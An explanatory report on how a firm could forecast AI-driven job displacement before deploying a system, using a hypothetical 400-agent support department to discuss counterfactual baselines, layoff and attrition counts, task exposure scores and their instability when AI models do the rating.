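# Predicting a Firm's Job Losses from AI Before the System Is Deployed

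## The prediction a firm is asked to make

A workforce impact assessment is a written forecast of how an AI system will affect jobs at a firm. The firm writes it before deploying the system, and a complete assessment estimates how many jobs the system will remove, change and add. The closest comparison is the environmental impact assessment, in which a developer has to predict, before construction starts, how a dam or motorway will affect the land around it.

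People want such forecasts because the losses have begun to appear in the data. US employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). These counts come after the decision, when a worker can do little except look for another job. An accurate earlier estimate would be much more useful, but it is hard to get close enough to what later happens that a worker, a union or a government could sensibly act on it.

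### A firm with 400 support agents

A hypothetical firm employs 2,000 people, including 400 customer-support agents who answer enquiries by phone, email and chat. A quarter of the agents leave voluntarily each year (attrition), so the firm has to hire about 100 a year to stay at 400. Management plans to bring in an AI system that will answer enquiries, and someone now has to predict in writing what will happen to the 400 jobs.

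Headcount is the number of people a firm employs on a given date, here 2,000 in all and 400 in support. It doesn't measure hours, so it would not change if the firm kept every agent but cut each one's working week by a day.

A task is one piece of work, such as resetting a password or explaining a bill, and an occupation is a job made up of many tasks. Forecasters have often predicted the decline of an occupation from AI's ability to do one of its tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Matt Robinson points out in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* that Hinton was not wrong about the technology. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products with regulatory clearance.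 Demand for radiologists has still risen, partly because the population is ageing and partly, it seems, because reading scans was only ever some of the job. Radiologists also check what they see against the patient's history, judge how urgent it is and sign the report.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It is not a forecast of job loss, though people often read it as one. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures in use and concluded that they capture whether automating a task is feasible, but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely automation is and how quickly it happens. If the new system could handle half of a support agent's work, the firm would not necessarily cut 200 of the 400 jobs. It might trust the system with only a tenth of its enquiries. Or it might hand over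 everything the system can manage and keep all its agents because customers had been waiting forty minutes on the phone.

Displacement is the loss of jobs that would still exist had the firm not deployed the AI system, whether the firm lays people off or leaves their posts empty. If the invented firm has 340 agents a year after deployment, down from 400, the system displaced 60 jobs only if the firm would otherwise have stayed at 400. If sales were falling and the firm would have shrunk to 380 anyway, the system displaced 40 jobs. If the firm was growing and would have reached 420, the system displaced 80. Economists call the headcount the firm would have had without the system the counterfactual, and nobody ever observes it.

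A simple before-and-after comparison can give a very different result from one that also accounts for firms that did not adopt AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational customers of the code-hosting service GitHub during a period when many adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Among firms that never adopted it, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. An analyst who only compared an adopting firm's hiring before and after adoption would have blamed Copilot for a decline that also occurred at firms without it.

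Raymond and Dillon got round this by using the dates when each firm was due to review its GitHub contract. GitHub and its customers had set those dates before Copilot existed, and firms tended to adopt Copilot around a review, so firms with later reviews could be used to estimate what firms with earlier reviews would have done without it. Among firms that adopted because of their review dates, adoption had cut technical hiring by 29% after a year, from roughly 55 hires a quarter to 39. Separations, meaning people leaving or losing their jobs, did not change, and neither did total technical headcount.

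That finding was measured after the event (ex post), whereas a workforce impact assessment is a forecast made beforehand (ex ante). Exposure scores are also ex ante, which is partly why people mistake them for assessments.

### Assessment, notice and report

Three kinds of document deal with AI and job losses, and public debate mixes them up.

In a layoff notice, an employer tells workers about cuts it has already decided to make. US federal law and some state laws require one, known as a WARN notice after the federal act, before a mass layoff. A California State Assembly committee analysed SB 951, which the governor signed in September 2026, and described a duty to give 60 days' written notice before a layoff of 50 or more workers in a 30-day period where AI or other automation takes over their positions. By then the number is hardly a prediction, because the employer knows how many people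 it means to dismiss. A notice can also miss displacement completely. If the invented firm goes from 400 agents to 340 by refilling only 40 of the 100 posts that fall vacant in the year, it has no layoff to announce.

A report covers losses that have already happened, though its title may suggest a prediction. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would add a section to state law headed "Artificial intelligence impact assessments", which would require employers to report by 1 March each year on the previous calendar year. The National Law Review reported that the bill had passed the Legislature. Employers would estimate how many workers AI had displaced or put on shorter hours, how many it had led them to hire or give longer hours, and how many vacated posts they had chosen not to fill because of it. The third estimate would include the 60 vacated posts that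 a layoff notice misses. But employers would still have to decide which losses were "due in full or in part" to AI, which means judging what would have happened without it, even when payroll records show every departure.

An assessment has to predict both what will happen to jobs once the system is deployed and what would happen without it. The invented firm's forecaster does not know how well the system will answer its customers' questions, how much work managers will hand over to it, or how sales will change in the meantime. The closest legal requirement for such a forecast may be in the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985), under which an employer with a collective agreement must tell the union 120 days before a major technological change the "approximate number and type of employees likely to be affected", which is a broader term than "displaced".

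Most existing assessments do not estimate how many jobs will be lost. The Job Impact Assessment Tool in Partnership on AI's *Step 2* lists signals of opportunity and risk and instructs the user to mark each one present if its likelihood is anything other than zero, or if in doubt. The New Zealand unions' form, in NZCTU's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2025), has five boxes for the risk that workers will lose their jobs, from "no risk" to "critical risk". Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, set out seven questions for tracing an AI system's effect on labour demand and work through two cases, one of them customer-service chatbots. Their framework is meant to find the direction and rough scale of the effect, and they state that it does not give precise estimates of size.

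A ticked box is hard to get wrong but also hard to use, because after the hypothetical firm marks "serious risk", its agents know little more than they did when they first heard about the system.

### Why one firm is harder than a country

Government employment forecasts would be almost useless for predicting the invented firm's job losses, even if they proved exactly right for the country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) put total US employment at 176.2 million in 2035, up 3.5% from 170.3 million in 2025. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* shows customer service representatives, the occupation of the firm's agents, falling from 2,666,000 to 2,524,100, or 5.3%. Applying that rate to the firm's 400 agents gives a loss of 21 jobs over ten years, about two a year, in a department that loses 100 people a year anyway.

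Job losses are harder to predict for one firm than for a whole occupation, partly because differences between firms average out. The change at any one firm can be split into a part it shares with every other employer of support agents (how good the AI systems are, what they cost) and a part of its own. Suppose the firm's own part has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and varies independently from firm to firm. Across 100 firms of equal size, the average of these parts has a standard deviation of 20/√100, or 2 points. For a single firm, the standard deviation stays at 20 points, which is 80 agents out of 400. A forecaster of the whole occupation can therefore be badly wrong about nearly every employer and still be close on the total.

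Averaging does not remove the shared part of the error, so occupation forecasts can miss as well. The Daily Herald reported, from the statistics bureau's survey, that the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025. The bureau projects a loss of 141,800 over the next ten years. The two series may not cover the same workers, so the comparison is rough, but either the decline is about to slow sharply or the projection is too mild. The bureau advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of its projected changes rather than the exact values. It also adjusts for new technology conservatively, for instance when it sees convincing evidence of a lasting change. The bureau does not attribute every decline to AI. As TechInformed noted, it expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28% by 2035 and points to companies' use of automated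 phone systems.

A firm's own part of the prediction starts with its sales. Klinova and Korinek give the case of a firm whose workers each produce 10% more per hour with AI. If the firm cannot sell more than before, it needs roughly a tenth fewer workers. If it cuts its prices and customers respond by buying a lot more, it may keep everyone or even hire. The same tool could therefore reduce headcount at one firm and increase it at another.

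Job losses also depend on what managers decide. The head of support at the invented firm could leave vacant posts unfilled, move agents into sales, bring work back from an outside contractor, or use the saving to shorten queues. Task scores don't capture these choices, which have yet to be made. Firms also adopt AI at different times. Two and a half years after Copilot launched for businesses, 62% of the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied had bought it. Someone forecasting for the whole economy can use that percentage, but someone forecasting for one firm has to know whether and when that firm will buy.

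A firm's job losses also depend on its rivals. A firm that deploys first and lowers its prices may take customers from competitors, whose own support staff then shrink. Raymond and Dillon warn that this business-stealing could make the effect on the whole market worse than the one they measured at adopting firms. They also note that the market effect could be milder, since people whom the big adopters no longer hire may find work at smaller employers. These shifts partly cancel out in a national total but not at the invented firm, where a rival's launch next spring could make a careful forecast wrong even if nothing goes wrong inside the firm.

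The firm has records that no statistics bureau holds, such as its logs of enquiries, its leaving rate and its budget for next year. It also makes the decision that it is forecasting. If management announces that support will be down to 340 agents by December, it can go some way towards making that true. These advantages ought to make the forecast more accurate, but the firm's control over the outcome blurs the line between a forecast and a plan, and the counterfactual remains as uncertain as before.

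### Who would use the number

The agents themselves would use the prediction most directly. Someone who learns in January that 60 of 400 posts will probably be gone by the end of the year can start retraining or take an outside offer. A union could use it in bargaining. The Communications Workers of America represents US call-centre workers, and its template of questions for employers, *Sample Requests for Information on Workplace Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), includes a request for "a projection of how the tool or system will impact the headcount", along with pilot results, business plans and severance arrangements if the system eliminates jobs. Legislators want to know where to direct retraining money and whether to regulate. The federal bill that Giella describes, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would have companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of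 Labor. Sara Jacobs, one of its House sponsors, says that Congress needs such data to legislate and to prepare the workforce. The Walmart shareholders behind the proposal in PRI's *Workforce Implications of Adoption of AI & Automation at Walmart, Inc* wanted to judge whether the company's use of AI is consistent with its public commitments and supports its long-term value. Shareholders rejected the proposal, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Walmart Shareholders Reject Bid to Require AI Workplace Impact Report*.

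Of these requests, only the union's is for a headcount forecast. The bill would collect data on job losses after they happen, and the Walmart proposal was for principles and ways of measuring. The users also need different degrees of accuracy. A union negotiating a severance fund can work with a forecast of 20 to 100 lost posts. That range is little help to an agent deciding whether to quit a steady job, and an overly pessimistic forecast could lead them to give it up needlessly.

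### Where the evidence comes from

The best test would compare many past workforce impact assessments with the headcounts that followed. Without that comparison, the evidence comes from research on the steps in such a forecast and from similar attempts at prediction. Researchers have scored thousands of tasks for what AI can do, and others have studied whether the time AI saves leads to fewer jobs. Managers report in business surveys how many people they expect to employ, and later rounds record how many they did. The dates in many automation forecasts, including Hinton's, have now passed. Outside the labour market, developers have predicted environmental damage and government agencies have predicted the costs of new regulations for decades, and auditors have later checked some of those predictions. Weather and political forecasters have developed ways to score predictions stated as probabilities.

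## Defining job displacement so that it can be counted

Suppose a firm with 400 support agents writes in its assessment that AI "will affect about 12% of support roles". A year later it has 352 agents and has laid off nobody. The union can say that the forecast came true because 48 jobs have gone, while management can say that nobody lost a job. Neither is wrong, because the forecast didn't specify the outcome, the group of workers, the baseline or the date. A forecaster has to define all four before estimating anything, so that people can't later choose the reading that suits them.

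The unit is the group of workers whose jobs the forecast covers, and the choice of unit affects the result. Forty-eight posts are 12% of the support department but 2.4% of the whole firm of 2,000. If the firm moves ten agents from support into sales, that counts as ten lost posts for the department but none for the firm.

### The headcount identity

Headcount can only change when people join or leave, so for any unit and any period:

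change in headcount = hires − quits − layoffs

In the example 100 agents leave voluntarily, the firm hires 52, and it lays off nobody: 52 − 100 − 0 = −48.

Official statistics split the terms slightly differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* defines employment as everyone on the payroll for the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, whether full-time, part-time or seasonal. It puts retirements and transfers to other sites under "other separations" and groups dismissals for misconduct with layoffs. Here, "quits" includes retirements, so a firm that takes its numbers from such records needs an extra term for retirements, or the two sides of the equation won't match.

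The identity implies that the number of layoffs depends heavily on how many people were leaving anyway. If 20 agents left each year instead of 100, the firm would have to lay off 28 people to reach the same headcount of 352, even with the same AI system doing the same work.

Displacement can also show up in hiring well before it shows up in headcount, as it did in Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot. Because the change in headcount equals hires minus separations, a firm that hires fewer people while separations stay the same must end up with fewer people than it would otherwise have had. Presumably the shortfall after a year was still too small, relative to the whole technical staff, to detect in their data.

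### Four measures of the same change

A forecaster can choose among at least four outcomes: layoffs that the employer attributes to AI, posts that the firm doesn't refill after someone leaves, total hours worked by the unit's employees, and the gap between actual headcount and the counterfactual headcount without the AI system. Only the last matches the definition of displacement.

The table shows the result of each measure for the 400 agents in six situations. Agents work 40 hours a week unless the row gives another figure, and 100 leave voluntarily in every situation.

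| What happens | Layoffs attributed to AI | Posts not refilled | Fall in weekly hours | Gap from the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm hires 52; without the system it would have stayed at 400 | 0 | 48 | 1,920 | 48 |
| The firm hires 52; weak sales would have taken it to 380 anyway | 0 | 48 | 1,920 | 28 |
| The firm hires 100; without the system it would have grown to 420 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
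| The firm hires 100 and cuts the working week to 35 hours | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| The firm hires 100, lays off 48 and blames AI, but sends the work to a call centre abroad, as it would have done anyway | 48 | 0 | 1,920 | 0 |
| The firm hires 100 and drops an outside call centre whose 60 staff took its overflow calls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layoffs are the easiest form of job displacement to count, because each one involves an identifiable person and a specific date. But counting only layoffs misses all attrition, and it relies on the employer's stated reason for each layoff.

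Counting posts not refilled catches attrition, but it also includes posts lost for reasons other than AI, such as the 20 that weak sales would have removed in the second row. It misses the 20 posts in the third row, which never existed. The firm also has to decide when an empty post counts as gone. Under the statistics bureau's definitions, a job is open only if the position exists, the work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. A vacancy that a manager keeps in the budget but never advertises is therefore neither filled nor open. The assessment could set a limit, such as counting a post as lost after six months without an advertisement.

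Counting hours captures the shorter working week in the fourth row and helps show who or what took over the work. If the 352 remaining agents each work 44 hours a week, the department loses 48 people but only 512 weekly hours, or 3.2% of its total, so those who stayed have absorbed most of the departed agents' work and the AI system little of it. However, many firms keep no reliable record of salaried staff's hours.

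The gap between actual and counterfactual employment can include people whom employers never hired. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports a Stanford estimate that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below its expected level. Many of the young people in that gap were presumably never laid off. The estimate's weakness is that the expected level depends on the comparison group, so a different group would give a different percentage. Methods exist for estimating the counterfactual after deployment, but a forecaster has to specify it beforehand.

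### Contractors, outsourcing and jobs moved abroad

In the table's last row, 60 people have lost their work, but every measure is zero because they were on another company's payroll. The statistics bureau likewise counts the staff of outside contractors and temporary-help agencies at the firm that employs them, not at the site where they work.

Layoff totals leave out freelancers whose clients stop sending them work. This may be a large omission, because outside work is often the easiest to cut. *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. One in five said that AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a contractor or a coworker. Epoch AI cautions that handing over a task does not necessarily displace a worker. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI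 could put someone in their household out* (2026) quotes Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer who lost a job writing advocacy letters to officials and suspects that AI had a part in it.

Outsourcing can also produce the opposite error. A firm that replaces 48 employees with 48 people at a call centre abroad has cut its payroll, but an AI system has not taken over the work. The case is harder if AI made the move possible, for instance if a tool that suggests answers lets less experienced staff abroad handle difficult calls. Without the system, the 48 domestic jobs would still exist, so by the definition it displaced them, even though people still do the work. An assessment can deal with most of this by naming the country its unit covers and listing contractors separately.

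### How far real counts disagree

Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects employers' announcements of job cuts and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. The reasons in its *Challenger Report* (2026) for June include AI, market and economic conditions, closings, restructuring and loss of a contract. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to Giella.

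An announced job cut may not mean that anyone loses a job. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges and explains economic releases to traders, notes that the cuts may include openings the employer never filled. Some of the cuts may never happen, and the total of announced cuts does not separate layoffs from attrition. It also leaves out jobs that firms shed in small batches and covers only employers large enough or public enough to make an announcement.

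One company's announcement can greatly change a monthly count of job cuts. In November, Procter & Gamble said that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. According to trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), the company had earlier put the number of employees in the affected areas at 52,000, spread over 35 countries, so the upper estimate would be 15,600 jobs. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives 16,807 announced cuts in consumer products for November and 15,790 in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, up from 1,380 in Ohio a year earlier. Blumenfeld does not break either total down by company, but Challenger appears to have counted the whole upper estimate in a single month, although the plan runs to 2030 and covers many countries. If Challenger also attributed these cuts to AI, they make up about three quarters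 of the 20,992 AI cuts that 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Challenger report, gives for November.

The monthly AI figures also vary more than actual displacement probably does. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about thirty times the 1,265 in October, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Lichtenberg reports that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. They count only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI, which excludes hiring freezes and attrition. Their total covers 42 months, while Challenger's much smaller 2026 figure covers 11. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* put the AI total for 2023 to 2025 at 71,825. Adding the 2026 figure gives 214,218, or 193,226 without November. Over roughly the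 same period, Goldman's total is about 8% higher, although its definition is narrower. Faisal points out that the bank has not shown how it counts, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Goldman has also modelled the net effect of AI, which is closer to a counterfactual gap. In June it put the drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. Announced AI cuts averaged about 17,000 a month over the first half of the year. The net figure subtracts jobs that AI adds and includes hires that never took place, so neither number can be used to check the other.

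Workers' own answers suggest far larger losses. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling firm YouGov to ask 1,250 employed US adults, between 30 July and 4 August 2026, whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), Dixon reports that about 3% said yes and 3% to 4% were not sure. Three percent of roughly 170 million US jobs is about 5 million, more than twenty times Challenger's total since 2023, though Dixon considers 3% surprisingly low.

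The true number probably lies well away from both. Three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people, so a couple of dozen careless answers would badly distort the result. The respondents had joined YouGov's panel by choice, and none was out of work, so the survey missed anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another. Announcements leave out nearly everyone who worked for a small employer. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports a summer 2025 poll of people who had lost a job in the past year, which is a better group to ask. Of these, 9% said that AI had reduced the need for their role, 4% that it had replaced them, and 73% that it had played no part. The poll had only 139 respondents and a margin of error of about ten points, so the combined 13% could be as low as 3% or as high as 23%. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 14% of the executives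 surveyed reported reductions in their workforce.

### Why attribution is contestable in both directions

An employer may blame AI for a cut that has another cause, because it sounds better to investors to say that a firm is automating than that it is losing customers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports doubts about whether labour data support the employers' explanation. Other cuts are related to AI even though no AI system has taken over the work. Lichtenberg quotes Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm, who said in April that the money for the roles is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the jobs. A company that dismisses 48 agents to pay for data centres can honestly cite AI, but a forecaster could not use those dismissals to estimate how many enquiries a support system can answer.

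Employers may also leave AI out of their stated reasons for layoffs when it did play a part. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. An employer can then truthfully cite the economy. New York's layoff form includes a question about AI, and no employer has yet named AI as a reason, which could mean either that there have been no AI layoffs or that employers are reluctant to admit them.

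Workers' accounts of why they lost their jobs are not reliable either. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A worker who fears this may blame AI for a dismissal that had other causes, and one whose employer calls the dismissal a "restructuring" may never learn that AI was involved.

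Even if a firm is completely honest about why it cut jobs, two causes can each account for the same jobs. Suppose a support department has 400 agents. If sales fell and the firm had no AI system, it would keep 380. If sales held steady and it had the system, it would keep all 400 and use the system to shorten queues. With both falling sales and the system, it keeps 352. The department would have had 28 more agents without the system, and 48 more with steady sales. Those figures add up to 76, but only 48 jobs were lost, so the loss has no fixed "AI share". We can still ask how many more agents the firm would have had without the system, given its actual sales. Here the answer is 28.

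According to *Human Resources Director*, Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes. Naming the work would not settle whether AI caused the job losses, but it would give an outsider a claim to check. For example, if a firm says its system has taken over password resets, an outsider could check its enquiry logs to see whether agents still do them.

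### A template for a forecast

A forecast that someone else can check needs five entries. The right-hand column fills them in for the invented firm.

| Entry | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whose jobs the forecast covers | Employees of the US customer-support department, with outside call-centre staff on a separate line |
| Measure | What the forecaster will count | The gap from the counterfactual, with layoffs, posts not refilled and hours listed beside it |
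| Baseline | The starting headcount, and the expected headcount without the system | 400 agents in December 2026; 400 in December 2027, from a budget approved before the firm bought the system |
| Date | When the count takes place | The pay period that includes 12 December 2027 |
| Data source | Which records will settle it | Payroll, the personnel department's list of hires and departures, and contractors' invoices |

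The firm can then forecast that in the pay period that includes 12 December 2027 its US support department will employ 352 people, 48 fewer than the 400 in its pre-deployment budget, without layoffs. The baseline needs the most care. The firm has to write down its no-AI headcount before the system arrives, because afterwards it could decide that the department would have shrunk to 352 anyway and count no displacement. It should also record the sales assumption behind that headcount, so that an auditor has some basis for adjusting the 400 if sales turn out differently. Comparing December with December keeps seasonal hiring out of the result.

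Procter & Gamble's statement is more specific than most, but it still falls short of this. The unit is "product supply", and Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that the cuts will include contractors. The 52,000 figure counts employees, so the 20% to 30% may not apply to it. The measure is jobs cut, with no split between layoffs and attrition, and the date is "by 2030". The company links the cuts to both automation and a long-running effort to lower supply-chain costs, and it does not estimate how many jobs would go without the new technology. If product supply employs 40,000 people in 2030, the 23% fall from 52,000 would appear to match the announced range, but readers could not tell from the statement whether the 40,000 should include contractors.

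## Scoring the tasks an AI system can do

Once a firm has decided what to count, its forecaster needs to estimate how much of the work the AI system could do. For the 400 support agents, the forecaster lists their tasks, judges whether AI would help with each one, and weights the answers by the time each task takes. The result is a task exposure score. The firm could instead look up a published score, since researchers have produced them for most US occupations, but that score would depend on the researchers' choices, which can change it by tens of percentage points.

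### Building a score

Most published scores start from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors and that lists the tasks in each occupation. The current version covers 923 occupations and 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

The most widely used rule for judging the tasks comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. A task counts as exposed if a large language model would let a worker finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. People and the AI model GPT-4 sorted the tasks into four classes. A task is E0 if AI doesn't help enough, E1 (direct exposure) if a general-purpose chatbot alone is enough, E2 if the time saving needs extra software, such as a link to the firm's customer records, and E3 if it needs a system that can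 interpret images.

An E1 task gets a weight of 1 and an E0 task gets 0. E2 and E3 tasks get 0.5. To score an occupation, the forecaster multiplies each task's weight by its share of work time and adds up the results:

exposure score = Σ (share of work time × weight)

The table does this for the invented firm's agents, with time shares made up for the example.

| Task | Share of work time | Class | Weight | Points |
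|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine questions about bills and deliveries | 25% | E1 | 1 | 25 |
| Write up calls and draft follow-up emails | 15% | E1 | 1 | 15 |
| Reset passwords and change account details | 20% | E2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Check orders and issue refunds | 15% | E2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Identify faults from customers' photos | 5% | E3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Calm angry customers and settle disputes | 15% | E0 | 0 | 0 |
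| Train new colleagues | 5% | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 60 |

The firm would report that 60% of its agents' work time is exposed. This is not a forecast that 60% of the hours will disappear, because a task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes.

Twenty of the 60 points come from giving half credit to the E2 tasks, which take up 40% of the agents' time. The score would be 40% with no credit for those tasks and 80% with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle the right weight for the economy as a whole, because it depends on how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet. A single firm is better placed to choose a weight because it knows whether the system it is buying will connect to its customer records. If the contract includes that connection, the forecaster has good reason to use a weight close to 1.

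The score also depends on the time shares. If the forecaster counted all seven tasks equally, it would be 50%. Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether O\*NET calls them core or supplemental to the job. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude, the company's AI model, to guess how long each task takes. Mouchel and colleagues used surveys in which workers say how often they do each task. The invented firm can get better weights than any of these by timing its own agents.

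### Scores from abilities and from observed use

Edward Felten and colleagues scored abilities instead of tasks. They asked crowd workers how closely various AI applications relate to human abilities, then combined the answers with data on which abilities each occupation uses. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that they scored 774 occupations and rescaled the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If support agents score 1, their occupation is one standard deviation more exposed to AI than the average. These scores can rank support agents above roofers, but they don't measure the share of an agent's day that AI could speed up, so a forecaster can't convert them into a number of jobs.

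Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that this index and Eloundou's GPT-4 scores mostly measure how cognitive an occupation is. If so, a high score for support agents may show the firm little more than that they work with language.

Scores can also come from what people already do with AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic matched conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. In their formula, which Mouchel and colleagues set out, a task scores zero unless it appears in at least 100 observations (about 0.0025% of the traffic) and Eloundou's method gave it 0.5 or more. A task that meets both conditions scores between 0.5 and 1, rising with the share of uses in which Claude does the task outright instead of helping a person do it.

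Suppose only the first two tasks in the table pass. If Claude does 60% of the routine answers outright, that task's value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it does 20% of the write-ups outright, that task's value is 0.6. The agents' score is then 25% × 0.8 + 15% × 0.6 = 29%, less than half of the 60% above.

The lower figure may be closer to what firms do now, but it could also be too low. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had a value above zero, and a zero may mean that workers use another company's product. The formula also can't correct mistakes in the 2023 ratings. If Eloundou's raters judged that AI couldn't help with a task, the task scores zero no matter how many people now use Claude for it.

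### How much the answer depends on the method

Researchers now usually ask an AI model to do the rating, since judging 18,796 pairs by hand is slow. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models rate the same tasks with Eloundou's rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%. In Northwestern University's account of this gap, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, AI could affect between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks, depending on which model rates them. The share of occupations rated at high risk was 3% with one model and 51% with another.

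The gap is similar in Britain. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) used nine models to rate 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. Depending on the model, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Re-running the same model changed the ranking very little, but switching to another version from the same company changed it about as much as switching companies.

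The two studies differ on whether the models at least rank jobs alike. Yin says that the rankings barely correlate, whereas Henseke and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The rubric may explain some of this difference, because Henseke and colleagues described each occupation to the models and let them spread their answer across the four classes instead of choosing one. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and three models gave similar average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. So some rubrics seem to leave a rater much less room for interpretation than Eloundou's does.

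Even a stable ranking would not help the invented firm much. An economist comparing hundreds of occupations can use ranks, as Henseke and colleagues did, but a firm forecasting for one department needs the exposure level, which the models disagree about most. Support work may be one of the easier cases. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Exposure Scores* that Yin's raters disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work, and were more consistent on jobs that are purely physical or purely language-based. However, accountants do little physical work and are still one of Northwestern's main examples of disagreement.

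*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) proposes giving AI raters evidence to work from. Raters that saw only a task description changed more than 20% of their labels when the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the raters also had news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do, along with facts about the workplace, they changed fewer than 1.6%. Where the two sets of labels differed, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. The evidence-based scores were also closer to observed use of Claude.

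This makes the scores steadier, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. News about AI may be promotional, and judges may prefer a label because its rationale is well sourced. The comparison with Claude use isn't independent of the older ratings either, because Eloundou's scores are part of the usage formula. Better evidence also doesn't settle how much weight to give indirect exposure. The usage-calibrated index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* finds fewer exposed workers than Eloundou's scores do when indirect exposure gets the usual half weight, but more when only direct exposure counts.

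### Whether scores predict unemployment

This disagreement would matter less if the scores still predicted who loses work. The most direct test is in Frank, Ahn and Moro's *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025). They collected monthly counts of people drawing unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020, by previous occupation. They used these to calculate each occupation group's "unemployment risk", the number of its workers on benefits divided by the number on benefits plus the number employed.

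On average, one tested score explained 11% of the variation in another, and some pairs were negatively correlated. No score predicted unemployment risk well on its own. The best explained 10.7% of the variation in that risk across occupations, states and months, while Frey and Osborne's well-known 2013 estimate explained 0.1%.

Frank and colleagues did better by combining twelve scores in one regression, which explained 29.8% of the variation. (Lund and colleagues mistakenly give the number of scores as five.) A model using education, skills, state, year and season, but no exposure scores, explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%.

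The 29.8% measures how well the model fits the data that Frank and colleagues used to build it. They also cross-validated the model by fitting it on nine tenths of the data, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this until they had predicted every tenth. The gains from adding the scores persisted. But the held-out data came from the same decade as the rest, and they report no test of whether a model fitted on earlier years predicts later ones. If they drew the tenths at random, as is usual, a model predicting the outcome for construction workers in Ohio in May 2014 would probably have been fitted on data for the same group from April and June. A forecast made before an AI system is deployed can't use data from later months.

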